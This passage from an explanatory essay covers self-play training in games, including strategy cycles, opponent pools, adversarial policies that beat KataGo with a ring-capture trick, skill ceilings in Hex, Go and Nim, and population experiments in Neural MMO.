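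A claim of a plateau is safest when it specifies the learner, training budget and environment, as in "no new strategy in 190 million episodes with this network and these rules". Even that claim needs the results of matches against archived agents, the behaviour statistics and the transfer results to all be flat across several independent runs. Predicting that the plateau will last requires waiting much longer than any earlier gap between new strategies. In hide-and-seek, waiting three times as long as the longest earlier gap was not enough.

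Calling a game exhausted requires more evidence. New opponents and larger learners should have failed to break the plateau with budgets bigger than the original, and researchers should be able to argue from the rules that no useful action is left. In very small games, they can calculate the equilibrium instead of making that argument. For the sixth stage of hide-and-seek, the argument from the rules is fairly good, except for small teams that run out of time, but the evidence from new opponents and larger learners is missing.

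## Strategies that go round in circles

An agent can beat its last opponent every time without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner facing an opponent that always plays rock does best by playing paper. If it then trains against copies of its latest version, it switches to scissors, then to rock, then back to paper. Each version wins all its games against the one before, yet the fourth version is identical to the first. The Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. The learner never reaches it, because the best response to an opponent that always plays one move is a single counter-move.

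An opponent drawn at random from the learner's past versions, however, plays each move a third of the time. *Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses this by having the learner find the best response to the whole record of past play, not just to the latest opponent. After one rock and one paper, for example, the best response is paper again, which wins one game and draws the other. The learner still switches moves, but less and less often, and each move's share of the record approaches a third.

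In larger games, the forgetting that Leibo and colleagues warned about also leads to cycles. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, and training adjusts those weights to fit recent games. If no opponent has tried a certain attack for a million games, the training data no longer reinforces the defence against it, and other updates gradually degrade that defence. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules make cycling unavoidable for anyone who relies on one move at a time. More memory would help a Go program that cycles because of forgetting, since a single policy can handle both the old attack and the new one.

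### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game's strategies as a spinning top to explain where cycles occur. Height represents *transitive* strength, the kind of skill for which A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everyone, and widest at middling skill, where many styles counter one another. It narrows again towards the best play. They argue that games people enjoy tend to have this shape because players want both a sense of progress and a variety of styles.

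To measure the shape, they calculate a Nash equilibrium over a large sample of strategies and put every strategy it uses into a first cluster. They then remove that cluster and repeat the process on the remaining strategies until none are left. Earlier clusters contain stronger strategies, and larger clusters indicate more cycling. Rock, paper and scissors form one cluster of three, while a game without cycles yields clusters of one.

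The sample for each board game was about 1,000 tree-search programs that looked ahead to different depths, including some that tried to lose. Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards all produced the spinning top shape. Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among several battlefields, did not, because its clusters kept growing with strength. The boards are tiny, and the samples left out programs trained to exploit others, which matter for full-size Go.

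Human games show a similar pattern. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) studied more than a billion games from two online chess servers and found that cycling peaked at middling ratings, between about 1,300 and 1,700, where players were also most concentrated. They conclude that cycles tend to hold players back at that level. The overlap is weak evidence for this, because most casual players would end up in the middle of the scale anyway.

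### How long a cycle can be

The 2020 paper also proves that very long cycles exist. A game is *n-bit communicative* if each player can send the other n bits through its moves before a win or a loss becomes impossible. For example, a choice among eight equally harmless moves sends three bits.

According to the theorem, for any table of wins, draws and losses among ⌊2ⁿ⌋ players (2ⁿ rounded down), such a game has ⌊2ⁿ⌋ strategies that produce exactly that table. In the proof, each strategy has a number, which it encodes in its opening moves. It reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves and looks up the result in the table. The two then play to bring about that result, so the designated loser loses on purpose. If each player beats all lower-numbered players, except that player 1 beats the last, the strategies form a cycle of length ⌊2ⁿ⌋.

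Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative, because the first move decides the game. Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative, which is enough to produce any table of wins and losses among 47 strategies. For Go, Czarnecki and his co-authors split the board into two halves of 180 points and let each player fill their own half in any order. There are 180! such orders, which gives about 1,094 bits, and either result remains possible because a player can still resign. They round this down to 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Ten minutes of a modern video game, at 60 actions a second, gives at least 36,000 bits.

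The paper acknowledges that nobody would play these strategies, so the theorem does not show that a learner will meet such cycles. It does rule out training a learner by collecting every way of losing and teaching it an answer to each.

### How many opponents are enough

A small invented game shows why the number of opponents matters. It has three layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it. The top layer contains one strategy, T, the middle layer contains five, A to E, and the bottom layer contains one, Z. The middle five form a circle in which each strategy beats the two before it and loses to the two after it. For example, C beats A and B and loses to D and E, while A beats D and E.

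The learner keeps a pool of past opponents, looks for a strategy that beats the pool, adds it and discards the oldest. Training has succeeded once the learner finds T, but a middling strategy may also beat the pool and is probably easier to find.

| Pool | Middling strategies that beat every member | Middling strategies that beat the pool on average |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, C |
| A, B | C | B, C |
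| A, B, C | None | C, D |
| A, B, C, D | None | C, D |
| A, B, C, D, E | None | None |

With one opponent, the learner can go from A to B to C and back around. With two, it can still cycle, since C beats A and B, D beats B and C, E beats C and D, and so on back to A. If the learner must beat every opponent, three are enough to force it up to T.

Training usually rewards the average result, so even four opponents are too few. Against A, B, C and D, a second copy of D wins two games, loses one and draws one. When all five are in the pool, every middling strategy wins exactly as often as it loses, and T is the only improvement. The five also have to be different strategies, because E easily beats a pool of five copies of D.

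Czarnecki and colleagues prove that certain pool sizes are always large enough under the stricter rule. Once the pool has a member above the widest layer, it needs no more places than there are strategies in the lowest layer it occupies. Before that, the guarantee requires as many places as there are strategies in the widest layer, though the example shows that fewer may be enough. In their experiments, which used the average rule and always added the weakest strategy that satisfied it, small pools cycled in every real game, and pools above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all of them. No pool was large enough in a purely cyclic game, while a single opponent was enough in a purely transitive one.

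Outside such toy games, nobody knows how wide the layers are. Measuring them would require going through the whole game tree, which would be enough to solve the game directly. The practical advice is to start high on the spinning top, where the layers should be narrow, by giving the agent search or a model of human play.

### Keeping old opponents

The simplest remedy is to sample opponents from earlier in training. Bansal and colleagues did this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), where they trained simulated bodies to wrestle and play other physical games. When agents trained only against the latest opponent, one side often pulled ahead early and the other could not recover. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable and produced more robust policies.

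OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, played about 80 per cent of its training games against its current self and 20 per cent against past selves, favouring those that were still hard to beat. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions. Human players still found ways to exploit it, and Czarnecki and colleagues cite these exploits as an example of strategies that defeat a strong agent without being strong themselves.

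AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained such strategies on purpose. Its league had three kinds of agent. Main agents played one another and past members of the league, more often against those that beat them. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter could be a poor all-round player, because its job was to expose flaws for the main agents to fix. The final version reached the game's Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. The 2020 paper used 900 agents from the league to draw its StarCraft II spinning top, in which cycles emerged as the exploiters joined. The paper notes that these cycles may reflect the league's design more than the game itself.

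*Policy Space Response Oracles* (PSRO), by Lanctot and colleagues (2017), calculates which opponents an agent should train against instead of relying on rules of thumb. Leibo and colleagues describe it as building up a table of results between policies. At each step, the algorithm calculates the equilibrium of the current table, trains a best response to that mixture and adds the response to the table. In rock-paper-scissors, a table with only rock leads to paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to always play paper, which leads to scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response beats this mixture, so the process stops. The original paper tested the method on small grid-world games and poker. Larger games require a lot of computation, since each new policy needs its own training run and matches against all earlier policies.

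All four remedies can protect an agent only against strategies that get into the pool. For example, Gleave and colleagues (2020) froze Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers and trained new opponents solely to beat them, and the opponents succeeded. Those wrestlers were weaker than humans, however, so they might have lost simply because they lacked skill.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go programs seemed much safer from this problem. On the spinning-top account, cycles should be rare at their level, and search places them near the top from the start. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained an *adversary*, an agent rewarded for beating this one opponent. The adversary could query KataGo's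 network during its own search but had no access to the weights. It began with random weights and trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, then later versions, and finally later versions with more search.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It lost all 1,000 games against a version patched with a hard-coded rule against premature passing.

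The team then repeated the attack on the patched version and found a more serious weakness. The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. With 4,096 *visits* (simulated continuations) per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human, it still lost 97 per cent of games. With ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

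The adversary is a bad Go player, and the results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs and most amateurs beat the adversary. A team member who is a strong Go player learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games under standard conditions. The same player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the strategy against several other programs.

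Wang and colleagues see this as a conflict with the spinning top, and they are right about the layered version of the model, in which a strategy from a low layer should never beat one from a high layer. The looser version, based on clusters, is easier to reconcile with the attack because it claims only that a stronger cluster as a whole does at least as well as a weaker one, which allows individual upsets. The evidence for narrow tops also came from search programs on tiny boards, and such a sample would not contain an adversary like this one. The attack does refute the inference that a strategy with a superhuman rating is near the equilibrium.

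Self-play probably missed the flaw because rings rarely form in it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work by the research institute FAR.AI, that the program learns ordinary capturing races well but generalises too little from them to races that involve a ring. Two copies with the same weakness seldom build a ring, and when they do, neither can exploit the other's weakness.

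### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each, usually starting from an old one.

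| Program under attack | Defence | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same, for longer | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Direct training against each new adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
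| New program with a vision transformer | Different network design | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows are not a clean time series, because the adversaries had different training budgets. For example, *Beyond the Board* reports a win rate of 27 per cent against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, lower than the 56 per cent against its stronger successor. A separate attack on the December network, which did not involve rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

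The nine-round defence is a deliberate arms race in which the team trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it won again or ran out of budget. The final program rarely lost to any of the eight earlier adversaries, partly because its store of training games was large enough to include every previous round. Yet a new adversary that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing power. That adversary also used a ring, but with a different shape. The defence did have some benefit, since the new adversary's win rate stalled at 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096 visits.

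The third defence was a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that such a network might judge a long ring by local rules that fail. The new program played at about the level of top humans but still lost to a ring attack, so convolution alone cannot explain the weakness. The likely cause is self-play training, or deep learning more generally.

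KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger play at about the same speed. It gives no results against adversaries, and the vision-transformer experiment suggests that the new design will not remove the flaw.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so they propose finding attacks with less computing power and training against many more of them. They also suggest PSRO and similar methods, which might discover ring strategies on their own. No published work has shown either proposal succeeding at the scale of full-size Go.

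### A rising rating and a missing skill

For the years before the first defence, these results do show one skill plateauing while the rating rose. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, Wu writes that the weakness first came to light "in like 2020 or 2021", and that he tested other programs for it then. KataGo kept getting stronger by self-play, but it still lost to the ring attack in late 2022. It still had more to learn about the game, since novices can learn the defence in minutes. But its training games rarely included positions that taught the defence, and a rating based on matches between similar programs could not reveal the weakness.

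After December 2022 the pattern changed to slow and uneven progress. Adversaries needed more computing power for each gain in win rate than against the undefended program, and deeper search protected better than before. None of the defended programs met the stricter standard that Tseng and his co-authors call *human robustness*, which requires that a program never make a losing blunder that a human would avoid.

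More training of the same kind may not help. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* leaves open the possibility that much more training on ring positions would make KataGo impractical to exploit. Results from much smaller games, mostly simple forms of poker, are less encouraging. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of a self-play agent's legal moves at critical moments, and the agents did not recover with extended training. The adversary's advantage over random removal also grew with the size of the game, from 2.2 times with 50 states to 4.8 times with 5,531. This is indirect evidence about Go, because removing moves changes the rules, whereas the Go adversaries play within them.

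## How much skill a fixed game can hold

Every game with fixed rules and a limited length, including tic-tac-toe and Go, has a ceiling on skill, but the time needed to reach it varies widely. A child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly in an afternoon, while KataGo's public training run has produced more than 100 million games since 2020 and its networks are still getting stronger.

### The argument for a ceiling

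The first premise is that such a game has finitely many strategies. A complete strategy specifies a move for every position that could arise, so a game with ten positions and three legal moves in each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, strategies. Go has vastly more, but the number is still finite. Every point is empty, black or white, which allows at most 3³⁶¹ board patterns (about 10¹⁷²), and a rule against repeating earlier positions keeps games from going on forever. Players may also choose among strategies at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, but this only assigns probabilities to the same finite set of strategies.

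The second premise is that some strategy or mixture of strategies cannot be improved on. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite zero-sum game for two players, each side has a strategy that guarantees the best result anyone could force against a perfect opponent. In tic-tac-toe, that result is a draw. A learner that keeps raising the result it can guarantee must therefore eventually stop.

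This conclusion limits only improvement, and behaviour can still change forever in a cycle. It also doesn't cover skill at exploiting fallible opponents. A chess player in a drawn position may have twenty moves that keep the draw, one of which is much harder for a human to answer. All twenty guarantee the same result, but a strong player would pick the hard one. This skill also has a ceiling, since there is a best response to any fixed opponent, but the ceiling depends on the opponent.

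Leibo and colleagues are hopeful about self-play in Go and chess, and call the space of strategies in these games "huge but still finite". Whether their hope is justified depends on how quickly learners approach the limit of skill in these games and whether something else stops them first.

### Hex, where the ceiling is visible

To measure how closely players approach perfect play, researchers need a game whose perfect play is known and whose size can change, such as Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombus-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Although the rules are simple, computers did not surpass human players on large boards until 2020.

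Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies over the course of training and had every pair for the same board size play 1,024 games. MoHex, an existing program, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones set its Elo rating to zero, so an agent's rating shows how far it is below perfect play.

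On every board the best ratings followed the same S-shaped curve. With very little computing power, agents played no better than at random. Beyond a threshold their rating climbed steadily with each tenfold increase in computing power, and then it flattened at zero, where the best agents were level with MoHex. Jones fitted the climb with one formula for all seven boards:

rating = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

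Here C is the number of elementary calculations used in training, and n is the board's side length. Perfect play has a rating of zero, so on a 9 by 9 board it needs log₁₀(C) = (430 × 9 + 4,400) / 510, or about 16.2, which makes C about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. An agent trained with a tenth of that would be 510 points below perfect play and should win about 5 per cent of its games against MoHex. An agent trained with 1.6 × 10¹⁷ calculations would still have a rating of zero, because perfect play can't be improved.

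| Board | Calculations needed for perfect play | Rating gap between random and perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 240 |
| 5 by 5 | 7.0 × 10¹² | 780 |
| 7 by 7 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1,320 |
| 9 by 9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1,860 |

According to Jones's fitted parameters, adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven and widens the gap between random and perfect play by 270 points. Jones writes that the gap grows by 500 points, but 270 agrees much better with the gap of about 2,000 that he reports for the largest board.

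Reaching almost perfect play on the 9 by 9 board took just under three hours on one consumer graphics card. If the formula held up to 19 by 19, the size of a Go board, the same level of play would take about 270 million times as much compute. That is about 90,000 years on the same card, or roughly a month on a million of them if the work divided perfectly. Nobody has tested the formula at that size, but Jones found that a fit to the smaller boards predicted the larger ones well, and that the error shrank with each board he added to the fit.

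In Hex, agents' ratings rose smoothly, without the jumps Jones had thought might come with a key insight, whereas hide-and-seek progressed in stages. Jones's agents also managed without the large pools of old opponents that other projects use to prevent cycling, though he couldn't say whether this was because of the game, the small boards or his training settings.

Jones also describes a toy model, which he credits to Paul Christiano, that shows why steady gains are weak evidence about the ceiling. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time, about what Jones saw in Hex. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, the best of ten draws averages 0.91 and the best of a thousand averages 0.999. Even that close to the maximum, doubling the draws still wins two games in three. The rating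 curve flattens only if the numbers are rounded, so that the best players begin to tie.

### Rules, affordances and depth

Hex has the same rules and kinds of move on a 9 by 9 board as on a 3 by 3 board, but the larger board allows many more levels of skill. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) defines a game's *depth* as the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60 per cent of the time. A 60 per cent win rate corresponds to about 70 Elo points. By Jones's fitted Elo gaps between random and perfect play, 3 by 3 Hex has room for 4 levels and 9 by 9 Hex for 27.

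Depth is separate from the number of rules a player must learn before starting and from the number of affordances, or things a player can do. The card game Magic: The Gathering has thousands of different cards, many with their own rules, but Cauwet and colleagues estimate its depth at 3 or 4. Go has two kinds of action and a depth of at least 40, the highest in their comparison. Chess has at least 16 levels, checkers 8 and backgammon 4.

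Some of this difference is due to luck. In a game with shuffled cards or dice, the better player often loses, so the chain of 60 per cent steps is short. Someone who wins 55 per cent of single games would win about 84 per cent of matches played to the best of 101, so a longer contest between the same players is deeper by this definition. A contest can also be deep without requiring skill. Cauwet and colleagues point out that a contest over who was born first would be extremely deep, and that players could use their moves to signal numbers to each other and resign based on those numbers, much like the artificial strategies behind Czarnecki and colleagues' long cycles. Depth is therefore meaningful only for a stated group of players who are trying to win.

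The estimate for Go is based on human ratings, and programs have since added more levels. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above the program that beat Lee Sedol, which adds another 20 levels. A game also tends to be deeper on a larger board if the rules stay the same. Go on a 9 by 9 board has an estimated depth of 14, and in Chinese dark chess, a variant that starts with all pieces face down, the rating range of one set of programs rose from 271 to 324 points when the board doubled in size.

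Adding objects to an environment is therefore an unreliable way to increase the skill it can hold. A tenth tool may add nothing if it does what the other nine do, and giving the existing tools more space may help a lot.

### Stopping below the ceiling

Hex agents reached perfect play and stopped. Learners in other games stopped earlier, although their games were no richer.

Connect Four is the encouraging case. Computers can solve it, so researchers can rate agents against a perfect player. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) rated agents against solvers of varying strength and found nearly the same relation between network size and rating as when the agents played each other. The largest networks come close to optimal play.

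Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, then trained the same kind of agent on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players move seeds around a row of pits. Ratings rose with network size up to a point, after which larger networks played worse. These agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with different training settings earned higher ratings. Neumann and Gros suggest that the decline occurred because games of Oware and checkers converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions turn up unusually often in the training data. The largest networks got better at these positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more to the outcome.

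Nim is a more extreme case. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play needs only a little arithmetic. If the heaps hold 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, each number can be written as a sum of distinct powers of two, so that 3 becomes 2 + 1 and 7 becomes 4 + 2 + 1. Across the five heaps there are five 1s, two 2s, two 4s and one 8. The player to move can win if any of these counts is odd, by making them all even. Here the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, which leaves four 1s, two 2s and two 4s. Any move the opponent then makes will leave at least one count odd.

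In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It learned very small boards, but its progress broke down as they grew. It never became proficient with ten heaps or more, though they say one might have expected it to handle more than 50. They trace the problem to odd and even counts, which are notoriously hard for neural networks to learn. Covering a single heap in Nim removes every hint about who is ahead, whereas half a Go board still gives some indication. The network's early judgements are therefore no better than guesses, so the search that relies on them finds no better moves, and the network learns nothing from the next round of games. Changing the training settings made little difference.

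A person who knows the winning strategy for Nim has nothing more to learn from the game, and the program plateaued far below that level. The limit came from the learner, since rewriting the network's input as powers of two would presumably help a great deal without changing the game.

### Go and chess

Nobody knows the limit of skill in Go or chess on the full board, so the evidence has to come from how skill rises during training. It rose quickly at first. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after less than 2, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after 8. After its full Go training, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

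Against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Draws make it hard to measure differences in skill between the strongest chess programs, because many experts think that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Two programs that never lose a drawn position would have equal ratings even if one evaluated positions far more accurately. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the rating scale in chess compared with shogi and Go.

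Chess programs have nonetheless kept improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and that version 19 gained up to 44 over version 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56 per cent against it. Self-play accounts for only part of these gains. The developers design Stockfish's search and network by hand, and they train the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, a self-play program based on AlphaZero's method.

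KataGo gives a better view of self-play over the long run. Its third major run took 12 to 14 days to overtake the 19-day run before it, and after about five months it was more than 700 points ahead, according to KataGo's own history. Wang and colleagues report that the first 14 days used 28 graphics processors, or 392 processor-days, and the whole run used 6,730 processor-days. The last 700 points therefore took about 16 times as much computation as the first 14 days. That is a gain of about 570 points for each tenfold increase in the run's total computation, close to the 510 that Jones measured in Hex, though it looks like a sharp slowdown when plotted on a linear scale against time or computation. The match may be a coincidence, since the games and networks differ, but it suggests that KataGo was still on the steady part of the curve in 2020.

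Improving the learner can greatly reduce the computation needed. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) estimates that the original KataGo reached a given strength with about a fiftieth of the self-play computation that ELF, an earlier replication of AlphaZero, had needed. Similar improvements are now being made in KataGo's public run, to which some 1,500 volunteers have contributed games. The run received a model trained with a new optimiser in March 2026, a larger model in April and its first transformers in August. In the latest figures on KataGo's training site, the newest network was also the strongest. The developers wrote in September that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back, and that they expected "free further improvements" from a fix.

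The same site estimates that doubling hardware speed, which lets the program consider twice as many continuations in the same time, adds 150 to 250 points. This gives a rough test of how far away the ceiling is, because a perfect player would gain nothing from more time to think. Jones's Hex agents did stop gaining from it once they approached perfect play. By this test, KataGo is well short of perfect at the few hundred continuations per move used in its rating games. The test does not cover weaknesses that KataGo's networks share, such as their vulnerability to ring attacks.

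Rating points can also make the remaining gap look larger than it is on the board. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, although some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* (Korea JoongAng Daily) puts the handicap at about 18 points of territory. KataGo had 20 seconds per move. A program that would win nearly every even game against Shin may therefore be only about 18 points better over a whole game, because a small but consistent advantage is enough to produce a huge rating gap.

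Three games are a small sample, and Shin, who had prepared for months, said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. The handicap may also have hidden some of the program's strength. White starts such a game in a position that is lost against perfect play, so the guarantee from the second premise doesn't favor any move over another. White needs skill at setting problems for a fallible human, which Shin thought KataGo lacked. He said "it doesn't take desperate risks" when it is behind.

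On the 9 by 9 board, KataGo seems much closer to exhausting the game. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a database of analysed openings that has more than doubled in size since its first release. The great majority of lines rated as draws stayed draws, and the evaluations of most inferior moves moved closer to a certain win or loss, but the evaluations of some variations changed drastically. The main lines thus appear settled while some side lines do not, which is probably the pattern to expect when a game is nearly exhausted.

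### Affordances that nobody planned

The strongest reason to doubt estimates of a game's skill ceiling is that even its designers may not know everything it allows. Hide-and-seek's designers expected four stages and got six, because seekers could surf on boxes, so it seems rash for designers to call their own environment bounded.

The bound on skill depends on the program that runs the game, regardless of what its designers believe about it. A simulator that stores its whole state in one megabyte has at most 2⁸³⁸⁸⁶⁰⁸ different states. Box surfing was possible from the first episode, so finding it left fewer behaviours to discover. The same is true of bugs that nobody has found yet, as long as episodes have a time limit and agents choose from a fixed set of actions.

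The number of possible states does set a ceiling on skill in a fixed game, but that ceiling is far too high to predict what agents will do. A designer's list of tools gives too low an estimate of what they might do. In hide-and-seek, the same objects and rules produced two, four or six stages, depending partly on how much the layout varied.

Board games such as Go avoid half of the problem, since the rules define every legal move and no program will discover a new one. People still misjudged Go, and after thousands of years of human play, programs introduced new corner sequences. KataGo opened its second game against Shin with one that lasted more than 50 moves and settled a quarter of the board. Shin had memorized the sequence and followed it without an error.

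The reply also depends on the game staying closed. If agents can alter the simulator's code, or if people keep adding objects and rules while the agents train, the list of strategies can grow and the first premise no longer holds.

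## Many agents in a shared world: Neural MMO

Go, Hex and hide-and-seek each have two sides, while Neural MMO puts many agents into one world where they all need the same food and water. It is named after massively multiplayer online games, in which thousands of people share a persistent world. Joseph Suarez began the project at OpenAI and continued it at MIT. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version.

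### Eating, drinking and fighting

The world is a procedurally generated grid of grass, forest, water, stone and lava tiles. An agent enters at a random point on the edge with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 health points. It uses up one unit of each supply every time step, or *tick*. It loses one health point per tick when it is out of food and another when it is out of water, so an agent that did nothing would die after about 37 ticks. Stepping onto a forest tile gives an agent five units of food and strips the tile, which then has a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back on each tick. Water tiles never run out, but agents have to walk to them.

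These numbers limit how many agents the map can feed. A stripped tile takes 40 ticks on average to grow back, and in that time one agent eats the yield of eight tiles. A single agent can therefore survive easily on a map with 800 forest tiles, but the map supports only about 100 foragers, even if they eat each tile as soon as it regrows.

Agents can also attack one another. A melee hit does 10 damage to a neighbour, enough to kill an agent at full health. A ranged attack does 2 damage from up to two tiles away, and a magic attack does 1 damage from up to three tiles away and freezes the target for two ticks. Each point of damage moves a unit of food and a unit of water from the victim to the attacker. An agent receives a reward of +1 for every tick it stays alive, with nothing extra for exploring or killing.

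### Why a crowd

Suarez and his co-authors modeled Neural MMO on nature, where huge numbers of organisms compete for limited resources in a world that never restarts. Earlier game-playing successes involved at most a dozen players and rounds of about an hour. A two-sided contest can stall, but when many agents live off the same forests, any agent that forages better leaves less for the others. Using several populations with separate networks also gives each learner varied rivals, the usual precaution against cycling.

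The early versions of Neural MMO did not reset the map during training, so a newcomer could find forests that others had already stripped. This persistence was supposed to add long-term consequences. People play MMOs for hundreds of hours, and their early choices still matter much later.

The 2019 Neural MMO paper describes competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself" and compares environments to climates, since jungles produce more biodiversity than deserts. On this view, a large population leads agents to use more of what their environment offers, but it cannot supply what the environment lacks.

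### More agents, more of the map

To test the effect of the number of agents, the team trained one, two, four or eight *populations* in a world, each a group of up to 16 agents that share a network, so the worlds held up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents at a time. Every population trained for the same number of lifetimes. Average lifetimes in different worlds are not comparable, because a crowded world is harder. The team therefore followed game companies, which sometimes merge the players of two servers, and put agents from two experiments into one world to measure how long each group lived. The agents trained in the world with more agents always lived longer.

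Because this design changed the number of agents and the number of populations together, the team then varied them separately on one fixed map. Agents covered more of the map as their number rose, although they received no reward for exploring.

The effect was much weaker when the maps varied. Groups of 8, 32 and 128 all explored adequately, but the larger groups won the merged tournaments. Suarez and colleagues conclude that covering the map was probably easier than learning a robust policy, and that small populations learned brittle policies. Map coverage is therefore a poor measure of the skill agents gained from training in larger groups.

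These first experiments used a version without skill levels. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Neural MMO v1.3*, added a *progression system*, in which agents get better at foraging or fighting by doing it, but illustrated emergent behaviour with the older results. A repeat with progression came in Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*. The team switched combat off, trained for one day with room for 4, 32 or 256 agents, and got these averages:

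| Most agents present in training | Lifetime in ticks | Distance from starting point in tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 |

The Neural MMO paper attributes the short lives of agents trained in small populations to overcrowding and starvation in test worlds that held more agents. Each doubling of the training population added about 1.3 tiles to the distance agents travelled, so agents trained in a population 64 times as large went only twice as far. Part of that gain may come from longer lives, which give agents more time to walk.

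### What a niche is here

The second main finding of 2019 was that, on the fixed map, a single population tended to develop one deep path into the interior, while eight populations produced many shallower paths in different areas. The team calls this *niche formation*. Members of one population share a network, so any trick one of them learns soon spreads to all of them and gives no lasting advantage within the group. A population can still gain by finding an area that other populations don't use.

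In ecology, a niche is a way of surviving, such as eating seeds that other birds cannot crack. The niches on these maps are territories. The evidence is a set of pictures with each population's visits in a different colour. They show where agents went but not whether they foraged differently. A population that goes north may need the same abilities as one that goes south. Spreading out is emergent because the reward does not include it, but it is a fairly simple behaviour, and the team did not test whether one population could do anything that another could not.

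The finding also has a limit, since the 2020 paper reports that all exploration strategies were "saturated" with 32 populations. A fixed map has a limited number of separate areas, so a new population eventually has to share one.

The Neural MMO paper suggests that populations might also specialise in combat styles, which would be closer to an ecological niche. But its maps from worlds with mixed incentives to fight were noisy, and populations separated cleanly only where meeting other agents was a disadvantage.

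### Three skills and an unstable learner

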